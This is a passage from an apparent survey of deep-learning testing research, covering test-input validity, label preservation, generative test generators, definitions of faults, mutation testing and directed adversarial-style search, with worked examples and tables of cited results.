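The objection that successful attacks are a poor substitute for faults doesn't support the claim that coverage predicts faults either. It weakens the negative results of Harel-Canada and colleagues, but equally weakens the original evidence for DeepGauge's measures, which also came from adversarial examples. Aghababaeyan and colleagues avoided attacks and still rarely found significant correlations between coverage and faults.

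The results for strong activation coverage and likelihood-based surprise coverage still suggest a narrower claim, that for some networks and settings, activations far from those in the training data can indicate that someone has altered an input. Coverage may also show a tester where to look for missing natural inputs, but testing that requires a different experiment from most of those above. A tester would have to find natural images that fill the uncovered regions, label them, and compare the faults they reveal with those revealed by an equal number of randomly chosen images.

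## Whether generated inputs are valid and correctly labelled

Most test generators alter an image with a known label and assume that the label still applies. If a tool changes a picture of a 5 until the network classifies it as a 6, the tool reports a failure, even if the picture now shows a 6. Several groups have therefore asked people to look at the generated images.

### Validity, realism and label preservation

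Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, define a *valid input* as one to which a person can confidently assign a label from the task's own set. A photograph of a car is invalid for a classifier of animals, however sharp it is. *Realism* is a different matter, since an edited picture of a dog can look completely fake and still be recognisable as a dog. *Label preservation* means that the altered input still has its original's correct label. Here are three ways that a picture of a 5 might turn out:

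| Altered picture | Valid? | Realistic? | Label preserved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear 5 on a speckled grey background | Yes | No | Yes |
| A convincing handwritten 6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| A completely white square | No | No | No |

If the network labels all three pictures as 6, it is wrong about the first and right about the second, while the third has no correct label.

### Why a network accepts nonsense

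A square-root function can return an error if its input is negative, but a network normally has no check for invalid input. It accepts any array of numbers with the right dimensions, so an animal classifier given a picture of a car returns the name of an animal.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, pointed out that invalid inputs also affect coverage. In an ordinary program, an invalid input runs the checking and error-handling code but not the main calculation. In a network, valid and invalid inputs pass through the same neurons, so an invalid input can raise the coverage of the part that handles real images.

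### Three ways of generating images

- *Changing pixels.* DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter an existing image directly, for example by darkening it or adding faint noise.
- *Sampling from a generative model.* Such a model turns a list of numbers, the *latent vector*, into an image resembling its training data. Small changes to the vector may alter a digit's slant or turn it into another digit. A tool called Sinvad adds a random amount to one number in the vector. Another, Feature Perturbations, alters activations in the generative model's first layers but keeps them within the range seen in training.
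- *Editing a model of the object.* DeepJanus converts a digit into an outline made of curves, moves the points that control the curves, and converts the result back into pixels. This requires a good model of the object, and Riccio and Tonella found none that worked for everyday photographs.

### How an automated validator works

Checking thousands of images by hand is slow, so researchers built validators from a *variational autoencoder*, which uses one network to compress an image into a latent vector and another to rebuild the image from that vector. After training on digits, it should rebuild digits well and other pictures badly. The validator rejects an image if the *reconstruction error*, the difference between the image and its rebuilt version, exceeds a threshold.

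Take a row of three pixels in which a bright stroke crosses a black background:

| Image | Pixels | Rebuilt pixels | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digit | 0, 0.9, 0 | 0.1, 0.8, 0 | 0.02 |
| Same digit on grey | 0.4, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.19 |

A person can still see the stroke in the second image, but with a threshold of 0.1, the validator rejects the image because it has only learned that digits come on black backgrounds.

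Dola and colleagues set the threshold using images known to be invalid, such as pictures of clothing for a digit classifier. Their score is the probability of rebuilding the image, so images with low scores count as invalid. SelfOracle, a validator originally designed for self-driving cars, needs no invalid examples. The tester chooses what share of ordinary images it may wrongly reject, such as 1%, and SelfOracle sets the threshold from its errors on the training data.

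### Invalid images and coverage

Dola and colleagues ran DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic on four classifiers of MNIST digits and four of house numbers in street photographs. Their validator rejected 42% of the generated images on average, including every image from DeepConcolic. Of the images DeepXplore generated for the MNIST networks, it rejected more than 90% of those with a blocked-out rectangle but fewer than 1% of those with small dark patches.

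On LeNet-1, 100 valid images from DeepXplore covered 36 of the 52 neurons (69%). Another 100 images, which the validator had rejected, covered 35, and the two sets together covered 42 (81%). The invalid images covered six neurons that the valid ones had missed, but another 100 valid images might have done the same.

The invalid images covered at least as much as the valid ones in 72% of the combinations of tool, network and coverage measure. A third of all combinations involved DeepConcolic, which had no valid images, so its invalid images necessarily met this criterion. Without DeepConcolic the share is about 59%, made up of 27 of 32 combinations for DeepXplore and 11 of 32 for DLFuzz.

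The verdicts also depend on the validator. When Dola and colleagues used another generative model, PixelCNN++, instead of the autoencoder, the new validator rejected all of DLFuzz's MNIST images. The autoencoder had rejected fewer than half for each network. In Riccio and Tonella's study, whenever the human assessors agreed about a DLFuzz digit, they accepted it. The 42% is therefore better evidence that the images were unlike the training data than that they were unrecognisable.

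Dola and colleagues then added the validator's score to DeepXplore's objective. The new version produced 5.6 times as many valid images for MNIST and 1.6 times as many for house numbers. However, they used the same validator to guide the search and to check the results, so the gain for a human tester may be smaller.

### Five generators and 220 people

Riccio and Tonella tested five generators on MNIST digits, house numbers and ImageNet photographs. Each generator produced 100 misclassified images for each of the two digit tasks, all starting from a 5. Every generator except DeepJanus, which was tested only on the digit tasks, also produced 20 misclassified photographs, all starting from a pizza. Two of the 220 assessors recruited online judged each image, either picking a class or marking it as invalid. Riccio and Tonella discarded the images on which the two disagreed.

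In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of the remaining images that people considered valid, and the second is the percentage of those valid images that kept their label:

| Generator | MNIST digits | House numbers | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
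| DeepJanus | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | – |

On average, only 38% of the valid house-number images kept their label, and the figure was 9% for Sinvad and DeepJanus. Most of Sinvad's images were valid house numbers but no longer showed a 5.

Riccio and Tonella also ran SelfOracle and the validator from Dola and colleagues on the same images. The two validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people about validity 78% of the time, which Riccio and Tonella called a good match. But people also accepted most of the images, so a validator that accepted everything would have agreed with people about 88% of the time, averaged over the tasks in the same way.

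The validators were especially poor at spotting the images that people rejected. Excluding DeepJanus's house numbers, people rejected 65 images. SelfOracle, which Riccio and Tonella had set to reject very few ordinary images, accepted all 65, and the other validator accepted 55. But the validators rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's house numbers, which were black-and-white outlines unlike anything in the training data, although people recognised 46 of the 76.

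Better thresholds would not solve the labelling problem. An image of a 5 that has been changed into a perfect 6, but is still labelled 5, looks like the training data, so a validator of this kind would probably accept it.

### What 100 reported failures contain

Every image in the study counted as a "misbehaviour", meaning that the network's answer differed from the original label. Riccio and Tonella's figures make it possible to break down 100 such reports, to within rounding:

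| Tool and task | Assessors disagreed | Invalid | Valid, but label changed | Valid, label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz, MNIST digits | 1 | 0 | 1 | 98 |
| DeepXplore, house numbers | 32 | 16 | 11 | 41 |
| DLFuzz, house numbers | 27 | 3 | 35 | 35 |
| Sinvad, house numbers | 26 | 7 | 61 | 6 |

Counting only misbehaviours would give all four rows the same score. Only the last column shows confirmed failures, which make up about six of Sinvad's 100 reports. The network may also have misclassified some of the 61 images whose label changed, for example by labelling an image that had become a 1 as a 7, but comparing its output with the original label can't reveal that.

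When a network makes few real mistakes, a larger share of the reported failures comes from inputs whose correct label has changed, as also happens with exceptions to a metamorphic relation. Riccio and Tonella had earlier found, similarly, that failure-causing inputs were more likely to be invalid when the network was good.

### Small changes and their cost

Defenders of pixel-changing tools can cite DLFuzz, which kept the label on 99% of valid digits and 95% of valid photographs, but only 50% of valid house numbers. The house-number images are small and sometimes include neighbouring digits, so some may have been hard to read before DLFuzz altered them. Showing the assessors the originals as well would have helped to determine whether they were.

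The drawback of small pixel changes is that the tests stay close to their seeds. A faint change to a photograph of a pizza will not show the pizza from another angle or on a different table. Riccio and Tonella also noted that such images resemble deliberate attacks and would rarely occur in normal use unless the camera malfunctioned. They considered the images more relevant to security testing than to testing how a system normally works. They suggested generating new images with a generative model, discarding the invalid ones, and using the rest as seeds for small pixel changes.

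Generative models face a similar trade-off. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, pulled each latent vector towards the average:

new vector = average + ψ × (old vector − average)

With ψ = 0.6, a number that was 2 above the average becomes 1.2 above it. On MNIST, this raised the number of images that people accepted from 11 out of 25 to 20 out of 25, but it also made the images more alike, reducing their average visual distance from 0.194 to 0.152. A version that lowered ψ only when a seed failed the initial checks produced more varied images (0.252), and people accepted 15 of 25. The samples are small, but they suggest that testers can sometimes improve validity without giving up variety.

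### Diffusion models

A *diffusion model* generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step, often guided by a text description. Maryam and colleagues used the same search with an autoencoder, a generative adversarial network (GAN) and the diffusion model Stable Diffusion, and had 364 people assess the results. Each search started from 100 seeds, minus those that the classifier already got wrong. With the larger of two step sizes, these are the numbers of failures that were valid and kept their label:

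| Task | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 36 | 42 | 12 |
| House numbers | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 | 37 |
| Teddy bears | 9 | 23 | 46 |
| Pizzas | 15 | 44 | 63 |

The diffusion model performed best on photographs and worst on digits. Maryam and colleagues suggested that small, simple images give it too little detail to work with. Even on photographs, the failures it reported needed checking, since 63 of 73 were genuine for pizza but only 46 of 87 for teddy bears.

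Newer tools control the diffusion process more closely. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) attached a second network to a diffusion model and adjusted it until the classifier gave a chosen wrong answer, with a penalty for changing the image too much. People judged that 79% of the new tool's images kept their label, compared with 46% for an earlier diffusion-based tool, GIFTbench, and 29% for a GAN-based one, Mimicry. Average realism, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.75 for the new tool, 0.44 for GIFTbench and 0.39 for Mimicry. Only 20 people gave usable answers, and the survey included four images from GIFTbench. The new tool's images also stayed much closer to their originals than Mimicry's did, which may explain part of its advantage.

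Diffusion models can also edit real photographs, but the results are not reliably valid. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) studied a company that added rain, fog and snow to photographs of power-grid equipment. Labellers and the company's experts accepted only 54% of 6,493 edited images. The experts rejected images in which a defect, such as a cracked insulator, had appeared or disappeared, so they were checking whether the original label was still correct as well as picture quality.

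Ghobari and colleagues then built a validator that compares each edited image with its original on 13 measures and refers uncertain cases to a person. When people checked 19.5% of the images, 96% of the verdicts were correct. That figure counts every human verdict as correct, so the validator was right on about 95% of the images it judged alone. On a set of altered CIFAR-10 images, people had to check nearly half of the images to reach 96%.

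A second AI model can also check the generated images. *SafeFix* (2025) describes a filter that uses vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, to check whether each image shows the intended change and still fits its original label. The filter keeps only images that pass both checks. This tests label preservation directly, but the filter could wrongly approve an image that the vision-language models misread.

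*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) checks the network's output against a written requirement instead of a label, for example that a car must not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. A diffusion model changes one feature that should not matter, such as the colour of the vehicle in front, and the tool checks whether the car would now accelerate. In one case, changing that vehicle to blue, green or teal consistently caused failures. A person still has to decide which features are irrelevant. For example, turning a school bus into an ordinary car would be a fair test of this rule, but not of a rule about stopping for school buses.

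## What counts as a fault, and whether the tools found more than adversarial examples

In ordinary testing, a fault is the defect behind a failure, but researchers who test networks use the word more loosely. It may mean a single wrong answer, a group of wrong answers with one cause, a defect in the training program or data, or a defect a tester inserted on purpose. Whether DeepXplore and its successors found anything new depends partly on which of these meanings one uses.

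### One weakness, four counts

Suppose developers train a classifier on 50,000 photographs, only 100 of which show dark scenes. When they test it on 950 daylight photographs and 50 dark ones, it misclassifies 20 of the daylight photographs and 40 of the dark ones.

| What counts as a fault | In this example | How many |
|---|---|---|
| A single wrong answer | Each misread photograph | 60 |
| A group of wrong answers with one cause | The misread dark photographs, and any groups among the other 20 | At least 1 |
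| A defect in the training program or data | The shortage of dark photographs | 1, plus any defects behind the other errors |
| An inserted mutant | A copy of a better network, retrained after a tester deletes most of its dark photographs | As many as the tester makes |

*Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) treats every misclassified input as a bug. Such bugs are easy to count because the tester needs only the correct labels, but near-copies of one photograph inflate the total.

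Grouping the wrong answers brings the count closer to the number of causes, but the result depends on how the tester groups them. Grouping by brightness puts all the misclassified dark photographs together, while grouping by content separates dark cars from dark dogs. Aghababaeyan and colleagues clustered failures to count faults, and they included the correct and predicted classes in each image's description. Their method could therefore count a single weakness on dark photographs as several faults.

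There is some evidence that failures with a shared cause resemble one another. De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella (2025), in *TopoMap*, grouped test inputs by their features without looking at the network under test. They then inserted known faults into networks and checked which inputs exposed them. The inputs that did were concentrated in a few groups, often just one. Groups containing 9% of the inputs exposed the faults with 100% probability, compared with 65% for the same number of random inputs. However, they combined groups according to how well the groups exposed the inserted faults. A tester looking for an unknown fault would still have to find the right group.

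The shortage of dark photographs is closest to what a programmer means by a fault, because correcting it should remove many failures at once. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024) say a fault exists when a network is inadequate for its task and the root cause is a human error during development or training. By this definition, the same training set could be faulty for a security camera but adequate for a classifier used only in daylight.

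The tester already knows what is wrong with a mutant and uses it to evaluate the test suite. If the suite has no dark photographs, the mutant may score as well as the original, which shows that the suite has a gap.

### The faults that developers describe

In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019), Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues studied the mistakes developers make in practice. They read 477 discussions on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and 582 bug reports, proposed changes and code changes on GitHub. Only 149 of these 1,059 artefacts described a fault specific to deep learning. The team also interviewed 10 researchers and 10 practitioners.

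The result was a list of 92 fault types under five headings: the model's structure, the shape and format of its data, training, the use of graphics processors, and calls to software libraries. The interviews supplied 27 types that were not in the artefacts. In a follow-up survey of 21 other developers, at least half had encountered 13 of the 15 fault categories in the questionnaire.

The two sources gave very different pictures:

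| Fault type | Mentions in artefacts | Mentions in interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Array of numbers with the wrong shape | 21 | 5 |
| Wrong use of a library | 10 | 0 |
| Missing preprocessing of training data | 11 | 22 |
| Unsuitable network structure | 1 | 15 |
| Not enough training data | 0 | 14 |
| Wrong labels in training data | 1 | 12 |

Humbatova and colleagues expected this, because developers can rarely solve a training problem by asking on a forum. A developer can post the line of code that crashes, but can't easily post a dataset and ask what is missing from it.

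The weakness on the dark photographs is hard to classify, even with a list of 92 fault types. It could count as "not enough training data", since the training set has too few such photographs. But one interviewee described improving performance in low light through data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of training images, and the taxonomy lists missing augmentation as a separate fault. The same weakness can therefore fit either category, depending on how the developer chooses to fix it.

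Many of the listed faults can also be found without specially designed test inputs. An array with the wrong shape often stops the program, and a badly chosen learning rate (the size of the training steps) can lower accuracy on all kinds of input. One interviewee had seen accuracy change by 10% to 15% because of the learning rate. An ordinary held-out test set would reveal a drop like that, but it could easily miss a weakness on rare dark images.

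### Inserting faults on purpose

In *mutation testing*, a tester makes many mutants of a program and runs the test suite on each one. The suite "kills" a mutant if a test that passes on the original fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills, excluding any that behave exactly like the original.

DeepCrime, a tool that Humbatova and other researchers released in 2021, makes mutants of networks using 24 rules for inserting faults. The rules are based on the taxonomy and two other collections of real faults. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) lists them. Five alter the training data, for example by changing labels, deleting examples or making rare classes rarer. The others change settings such as the learning rate, the loss function or the number of passes through the data.

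None of the rules specifically removes dark images. Darkness is not a class, so a rule that unbalances the classes would not create the weakness in the example. A tester who suspected that weakness would have to write a new rule.

DeepCrime changes the training data or program, so it has to train every mutant from scratch. Training is partly random, so two networks trained on identical data will differ a little. DeepCrime therefore trains several copies of each mutant and of the original, and uses a statistical test to decide whether the test suite has killed the mutant.

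Another tool, DeepMutation++, avoids retraining by altering a network that has already been trained. It can add noise to the weights, switch off neurons, or remove or duplicate a layer. *TensorMutation* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2026) cites a comparison in which mutation testing of one LeNet-5 digit classifier took under 49 minutes with DeepMutation++ and over 123 hours with DeepCrime.

### How real the "real" faults are

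Researchers need real faults to find out whether mutants resemble them. Jahangirova and colleagues examined five collections that other researchers had used for this sort of work. Of the 490 faults, they set aside 185 as unsuitable. In some cases the source had disappeared, and in others the "faulty" and "fixed" programs were identical. They then checked the remaining 305 against four conditions:

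- the faulty code matches the code in the original report;
- the correction matches one proposed there;
- the training data match the data in the report;
- the training data are realistic.

Only 47 faults (15%) met all four conditions. One that did not came from a forum question about predicting the toxicity of chemicals. The questioner's network never predicted a negative number because its output passed through a ReLU. The benchmark version kept the ReLU but replaced the chemical data with the list of target values that the questioner had posted as an illustration, arranged into eight columns. The network therefore no longer had a meaningful task.

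Jahangirova and colleagues then tried to reproduce the faults. They dropped the two conditions on training data for one collection of array-shape faults, because those faults do not depend on realistic data. This left 90 candidates, of which they reproduced 49.

They also compared the 305 faults with DeepCrime's rules and found that the tool could imitate 62 of them (20%). The figure is low partly because of the choice of benchmarks. One collection consists of array-shape faults, which DeepCrime is not designed to imitate, and another uses a software library that DeepCrime does not support. Without those two collections, the share rises to 43%.

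About 84% of the faults in these benchmarks came from Stack Overflow, where Humbatova and colleagues had found almost no complaints about missing or mislabelled training data. A tool that does well on the benchmarks has therefore had little testing on problems like the dark photographs.

### Do mutants behave like real faults?

A mutant can be useful even if its defect looks nothing like a real one, as long as the same tests expose both. In their 2025 study, Ahmed and colleagues measured this by training five copies of each network. For each test input, they calculated how often the original was right while the faulty network was wrong, and did the same for the mutants. Suppose three photographs give these results:

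| Photograph | Exposes the real fault | Exposes the mutant | Smaller value | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

*Coupling strength* is the total of the smaller values divided by the mutant's total, here 0.8/1.2 = 0.67. It is high when the tests that expose the mutant also expose the real fault. *Overlap* is the total of the smaller values divided by the total of the larger ones, here 0.8/2.0 = 0.40. Overlap also falls when the real fault causes failures that the mutant does not.

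Of the 86 real faults studied, DeepCrime's mutants had a higher median coupling strength than DeepMutation++'s for 56 and a higher median overlap for 64, with ties counted in DeepCrime's favour. The differences were also statistically significant in tests that did not depend on how ties were counted. So inserting a fault before training seems to produce a more realistic mutant.

The more realistic mutants still reproduce only a small part of what the real faults do, although a test that exposes a mutant has a fair chance of exposing the real fault too. For most of DeepCrime's rules, median coupling strength was above 0.5, but median overlap was only about 0.15 to 0.25. For the 19 faults in training data, overlap never reached 0.4.

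Problems with the benchmarks also affect the comparison. Of the 86 faults, 25 came from the DeepFD collection, in which Jahangirova and colleagues had found that only 2 of 36 faults met all four conditions.

For TensorMutation, the same researchers trained a network to predict how a DeepCrime mutation would change another network's weights, so that they could make a similar mutant without retraining. They compared the results with 12 real faults:

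| Source of the mutants | Median overlap with the real fault |
|---|---|
| TensorMutation | 0.181 |
| DeepCrime | 0.130 |
| Random weight changes | 0.117 |
| DeepMutation++ | 0.058 |

The third row is the most awkward for mutation testing. Random changes to the weights, of the same overall size as TensorMutation's, resembled the real faults almost as closely as DeepCrime's mutants, which are based on years of research into real faults. The sample is small, and two of the 12 faults had such poor test sets that every method scored zero on them. Ahmed and colleagues did not test DeepCrime directly against the random changes, and TensorMutation's only statistically significant lead was over DeepMutation++, not over the random changes.

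A high mutation score shows that a test suite detects many kinds of damage to a network, but it doesn't measure what share of real faults the suite would catch.

### Is the training set part of the program or part of the test?

In *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, Panichella and Liem (2021) raised a more basic objection. In ordinary mutation testing, the tester changes the program and leaves the tests alone, but for a neural network it is not obvious what counts as the program and what counts as the tests.

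They compared training to test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests first and then revise the program until it passes. On this view, the training examples are the tests, the labels are the expected results, and the training algorithm is the programmer. Changing labels in the training set therefore changes the tests. The held-out test set is a second suite, which developers run on the finished network.

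By this reasoning, only changes to an already trained network are true mutations of the program. But Panichella and Liem found many of those changes unrealistic, since no training algorithm would duplicate a layer or swap an activation function. Mutation testers therefore have to choose between realistic faults and mutations in the usual sense. Later measurements of DeepMutation++ support the finding that many of these mutations are unrealistic.

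They also questioned two assumptions behind mutation testing. The first is that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, so small changes imitate their mistakes well. But nobody can say how close a network is to being correct, and a perfect score on the training set would suggest that it had memorised the examples. The second is that tests that catch simple faults will also catch most complex ones. But it is unclear what a simple fault in a network would be, since retraining on the same data can change many weights without anyone inserting a fault.

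In the dark photographs example, every image in the training set may be sharp and correctly labelled, and the defect exists only in the collection as a whole. Panichella and Liem made the same point about biased data, which nobody can recognise from a single example. For such problems, they recommended testing the whole system against its users' needs.

Mutation testing can still be useful in a more modest form despite this criticism. If a test set can't distinguish a network trained with plenty of dark photographs from one trained with few, the test set needs more dark photographs. This is true whether the training set counts as program or test. But the developer can no longer rely on the justification from ordinary software for treating the mutation score as a forecast of how many real faults the test set will find.

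### If any wrong answer will do

Wang and colleagues used the broad definition of a bug to argue that testers should stop aiming for diversity and search directly for inputs that a classifier mislabels. It makes sense for a fuzzer to try varied inputs on ordinary programs because they can fail in many unforeseen ways, but a classifier has one well-defined way to fail, which is to give the wrong label. Some tools for ordinary software similarly search for one suspected type of bug.

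One of their scores, the *margin*, resembles the one that guided Maryam and colleagues' search, but with the sign reversed, so a positive margin means that the network is wrong. For a small change d to the image, the gradient g of the margin gives a quick estimate:

margin(x + d) ≈ margin(x) + g · d

If each pixel may change by at most ε, the estimate is largest when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient:

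d = ε × sign(g)

Using the training loss instead of the margin gives the fast gradient sign method, one of the earliest attacks on deep networks. Repeating it in several steps gives *projected gradient descent*, a standard attack.

On the toy network that sorts two-pixel images into "car" and "face", the formula with ε = 0.03 turns (0.6, 0.4) into (0.57, 0.43), the same adversarial example as before.

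Directed search also worked for larger changes such as rotation, blur and altered brightness, where the estimate is too rough and the tester has to run the network on each altered image. Wang and colleagues applied such changes to CIFAR-100 photographs for five rounds, each time keeping the version that a given score ranked highest. The diversity scores favoured images whose activations differed most from the original's. The network started with an accuracy of 67.73%:

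| Score guiding the search | Accuracy after round 1 | After round 3 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 3.10% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Diversity, output layer | 4.77% | 0.33% | 0.23% |
| Diversity, middle layer | 7.33% | 0.92% | 0.77% |

The search guided by the margin did best, but by round 3 all three searches had made the network wrong on more than 99% of the images. The gap between the margin and the diversity scores was much wider for tiny pixel changes, where the diversity scores were almost useless.

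The result is not surprising, because the experiment counts wrong answers and the margin measures how close an image is to a wrong answer. It doesn't show that directed search finds more causes of wrong answers. If darkening photographs is the easiest way to cause errors, a directed search may darken every one and never reveal that the classifier also fails on blurred photographs. Wang and colleagues noted that diversity still matters for detecting bias, because tests drawn from one group of people can miss poor performance on another.

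### Sorting the finds

The tools' results are a mixture, as these examples show:

| Find | How it came about | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs that DLFuzz made the network misread | Faint pixel changes guided by the gradient | Adversarial examples |
| Malicious apps that DeepXplore got past detectors | Extra entries in the app's manifest | Attacks, like disguised spam |
| DeepXplore's wrong turn on a darker road | A change in overall brightness | Failure in a plausible condition |
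| DeepTest's steering errors | Added rain or fog, among other changes | Failures in plausible conditions, if the images are realistic enough |
| TensorFuzz's undefined outputs | Random mutation | A numerical defect, planted in advance |
| Sinvad's house numbers | Changes inside a generative model | Mostly images whose correct label had changed |

Most of these tools looked for failures by searching for adversarial examples under different limits. DeepXplore follows a gradient towards inputs on which models disagree, and DLFuzz follows one towards inputs that a model gets wrong. Replacing the usual limit on pixel changes with a limit on lighting alters what the search can find but leaves the procedure much the same.

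The limit on how an image may be changed matters a great deal in practice, though. An attack that can adjust each of 784 pixels separately can find a pattern that no camera would produce. A search that can only darken the whole image varies a single number, and any error it finds might also occur in a photograph taken on a cloudy evening.

To check whether DeepXplore found more than adversarial examples, a tester can darken many photographs by random amounts instead of searching for brightness levels that cause errors. If the random changes also cause errors, the network is generally weak on dark images. If only a few carefully chosen brightness levels cause errors, the result is closer to an ordinary adversarial example. Szegedy and colleagues found that random noise caused no errors in a network that much smaller, carefully chosen changes could defeat. DeepXplore's totals don't distinguish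 between the two cases because they are counts of successful searches, not the share of dark images that the network gets wrong.

In one experiment, DeepXplore helped locate a defect in the training data. Pei and colleagues trained one LeNet-5 on the MNIST digits and another on a copy in which 30% of the 9s, roughly 1,800 images, were mislabelled as 1s. They used DeepXplore to generate images that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1. By searching for the training images most similar to the generated ones, they identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images.

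This goes beyond finding adversarial examples, because it tells the developer what to correct. But the conditions were very favourable, since the researchers knew which two digits to compare and had a second network trained on correct labels. Anyone with both sets of labels could find the errors by comparing the two sets. The researchers also did not report how many correctly labelled images the search picked out by mistake, which a developer would need to know before deleting anything.

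### Planted biases and failures that adversarial training left

*Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct attempt to find faults that adversarial examples miss. Each test starts with an image that a generative model produces for a chosen class. A search then alters activations in the generator's first six layers, which control features such as an object's shape and position, until the classifier gives a chosen wrong answer. In earlier experiments, people judged that about 80% of such images had kept their label.

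One study trained eight classifiers to rely on an irrelevant feature, so that the faults would be known in advance. For one classifier, buildings in the training images were labelled "palace" if the sky was clear and "castle" if it was cloudy, whatever the building was. The study then generated 200 tests for each classifier, half for each direction of change between the two labels, and the tests were judged by eye to count how many showed the planted feature changing. A test exposed the bias if, for example, clouds appeared as the label changed from "palace" to "castle".

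| Planted rule | First class to second | Second class to first |
|---|---|---|
| Strong colours mean "alp", weak colours "volcano" | 94% | 88% |
| Clear sky means "palace", cloudy sky "castle" | 67% | 73% |
| Snow means "wolf", grass "husky" | 68% | 36% |
| Leaves mean "orange", no leaves "lemon" | 69% | 11% |
| Handle on the right means "coffee mug", on the left "cup" | 15% | 16% |
| Downward slope means "screwdriver", upward slope "ballpoint pen" | 21% | 9% |

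Two other planted rules gave results between 25% and 48%. Dunn and colleagues suspected that the generative model caused some of the low figures. For instance, it rarely produces lemons surrounded by leaves, so there was little chance of showing that leaves change the label from "lemon" to "orange".

Even a modest percentage can be useful, since a developer who sees clouds in a third of the "castles" will start to suspect that the classifier is relying on the sky. But clouds might also appear sometimes with an unbiased classifier, because castles are often photographed in bad weather. Measuring the rate for an unbiased classifier would make the lower percentages easier to interpret.

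Dunn and colleagues argued that neither small pixel changes nor a fixed list of changes, such as added fog, could expose faults like these. They are right that small pixel changes could not, since these cannot turn snow into grass, but their claim about fixed lists is too strong. Mirroring a photograph moves a mug's handle to the other side and reverses the slope of a pen, and fading the colours would test the alp classifier. Simple metamorphic relations could therefore expose three of the eight biases. The generative method still has the advantage that nobody has to think of the right relation beforehand.

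In a separate experiment on networks with no planted bias, Dunn and colleagues generated tests that fooled a highly accurate classifier, EfficientNet-B4, some with small pixel changes and some with their own method. They then ran the tests on two other networks that had gone through *adversarial training*, in which developers alter the training images to be as misleading as possible while keeping the correct labels. If both kinds of test exposed the same weakness, this training should have helped equally with both.

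The two networks correctly classified 56% and 53% of the pixel tests, but only 27% and 24% of the new ones. The gap was smaller for tests that originally fooled a standard ResNet50, where the networks correctly classified 36% and 32% of the pixel tests and 25% and 22% of the new ones.

This is good evidence that resisting small pixel changes does not make a network resist larger, more natural ones. It is weaker evidence that the two kinds of change expose separate sets of faults, because the new tests change the pictures far more and may be harder for any network. The correct label may also have changed in about a fifth of them. Running the same tests on another ordinary network would have shown how much of the gap comes from adversarial training.

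The tests of EfficientNet-B4 also show the difference between finding a failure and finding a fault. Dunn and colleagues produced at least 200 failures for every pair of classes they tried, but could not trace them to a simple rule like the one about the sky. A developer would therefore know that the network confuses palaces with castles, but not what to change. Dunn and colleagues concluded that the network mostly relies on features that make no sense to people.

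### Defects in programs outside the laboratory

Testing a tool on planted faults shows that it can find faults its designers inserted. A stronger test is whether it finds defects that developers did not know about and consider worth fixing.

Numerical errors are the easiest to judge, because an undefined output is wrong for any input. Jahangirova and colleagues describe GRIST, a tool that generates inputs to trigger such errors. Its creators ran it on 63 deep-learning programs from GitHub and reported the bugs they found to the programs' developers. Metamorphic testing had comparable success with the forecasting program already in use.

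In both cases, the testers examined programs as well as the networks inside them. Neither case shows the makers of a deployed image classifier using generated pictures to find a gap in their training data and then filling it. For the dark photographs, that would mean collecting more night scenes, retraining the network, and testing it on night scenes not used in the repair.

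## Repairing networks with the failures that tests find

A repair to the earlier classifier, which misread 40 of 50 dark photographs, should correct those 40 errors, correct errors on untested dark photographs, and leave its right answers unchanged. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, call these requirements efficacy, generalisation and locality, and add that the repair should not take too long.

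The first requirement, in the notation of *PRUNE* (2025), is that a repaired network M_R must satisfy M_R(x) = y for every failing input x with correct label y. A developer could meet it without repairing the network, by storing the 40 photographs in a table with their correct labels and consulting the table before running the network. That would correct every known failure and break nothing, but the network would still mislabel the next dark photograph. A repair therefore has to be judged on similar inputs that were not used to make it, and on inputs that the network already handled correctly.

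### Why a failure does not point to a faulty weight

When `double` returns the wrong answer for 0xdeadbeef, a programmer can step through the code and find the line that adds 1. In a network, every weight on an active path contributes to the answer, and many different changes to the weights would correct an error.

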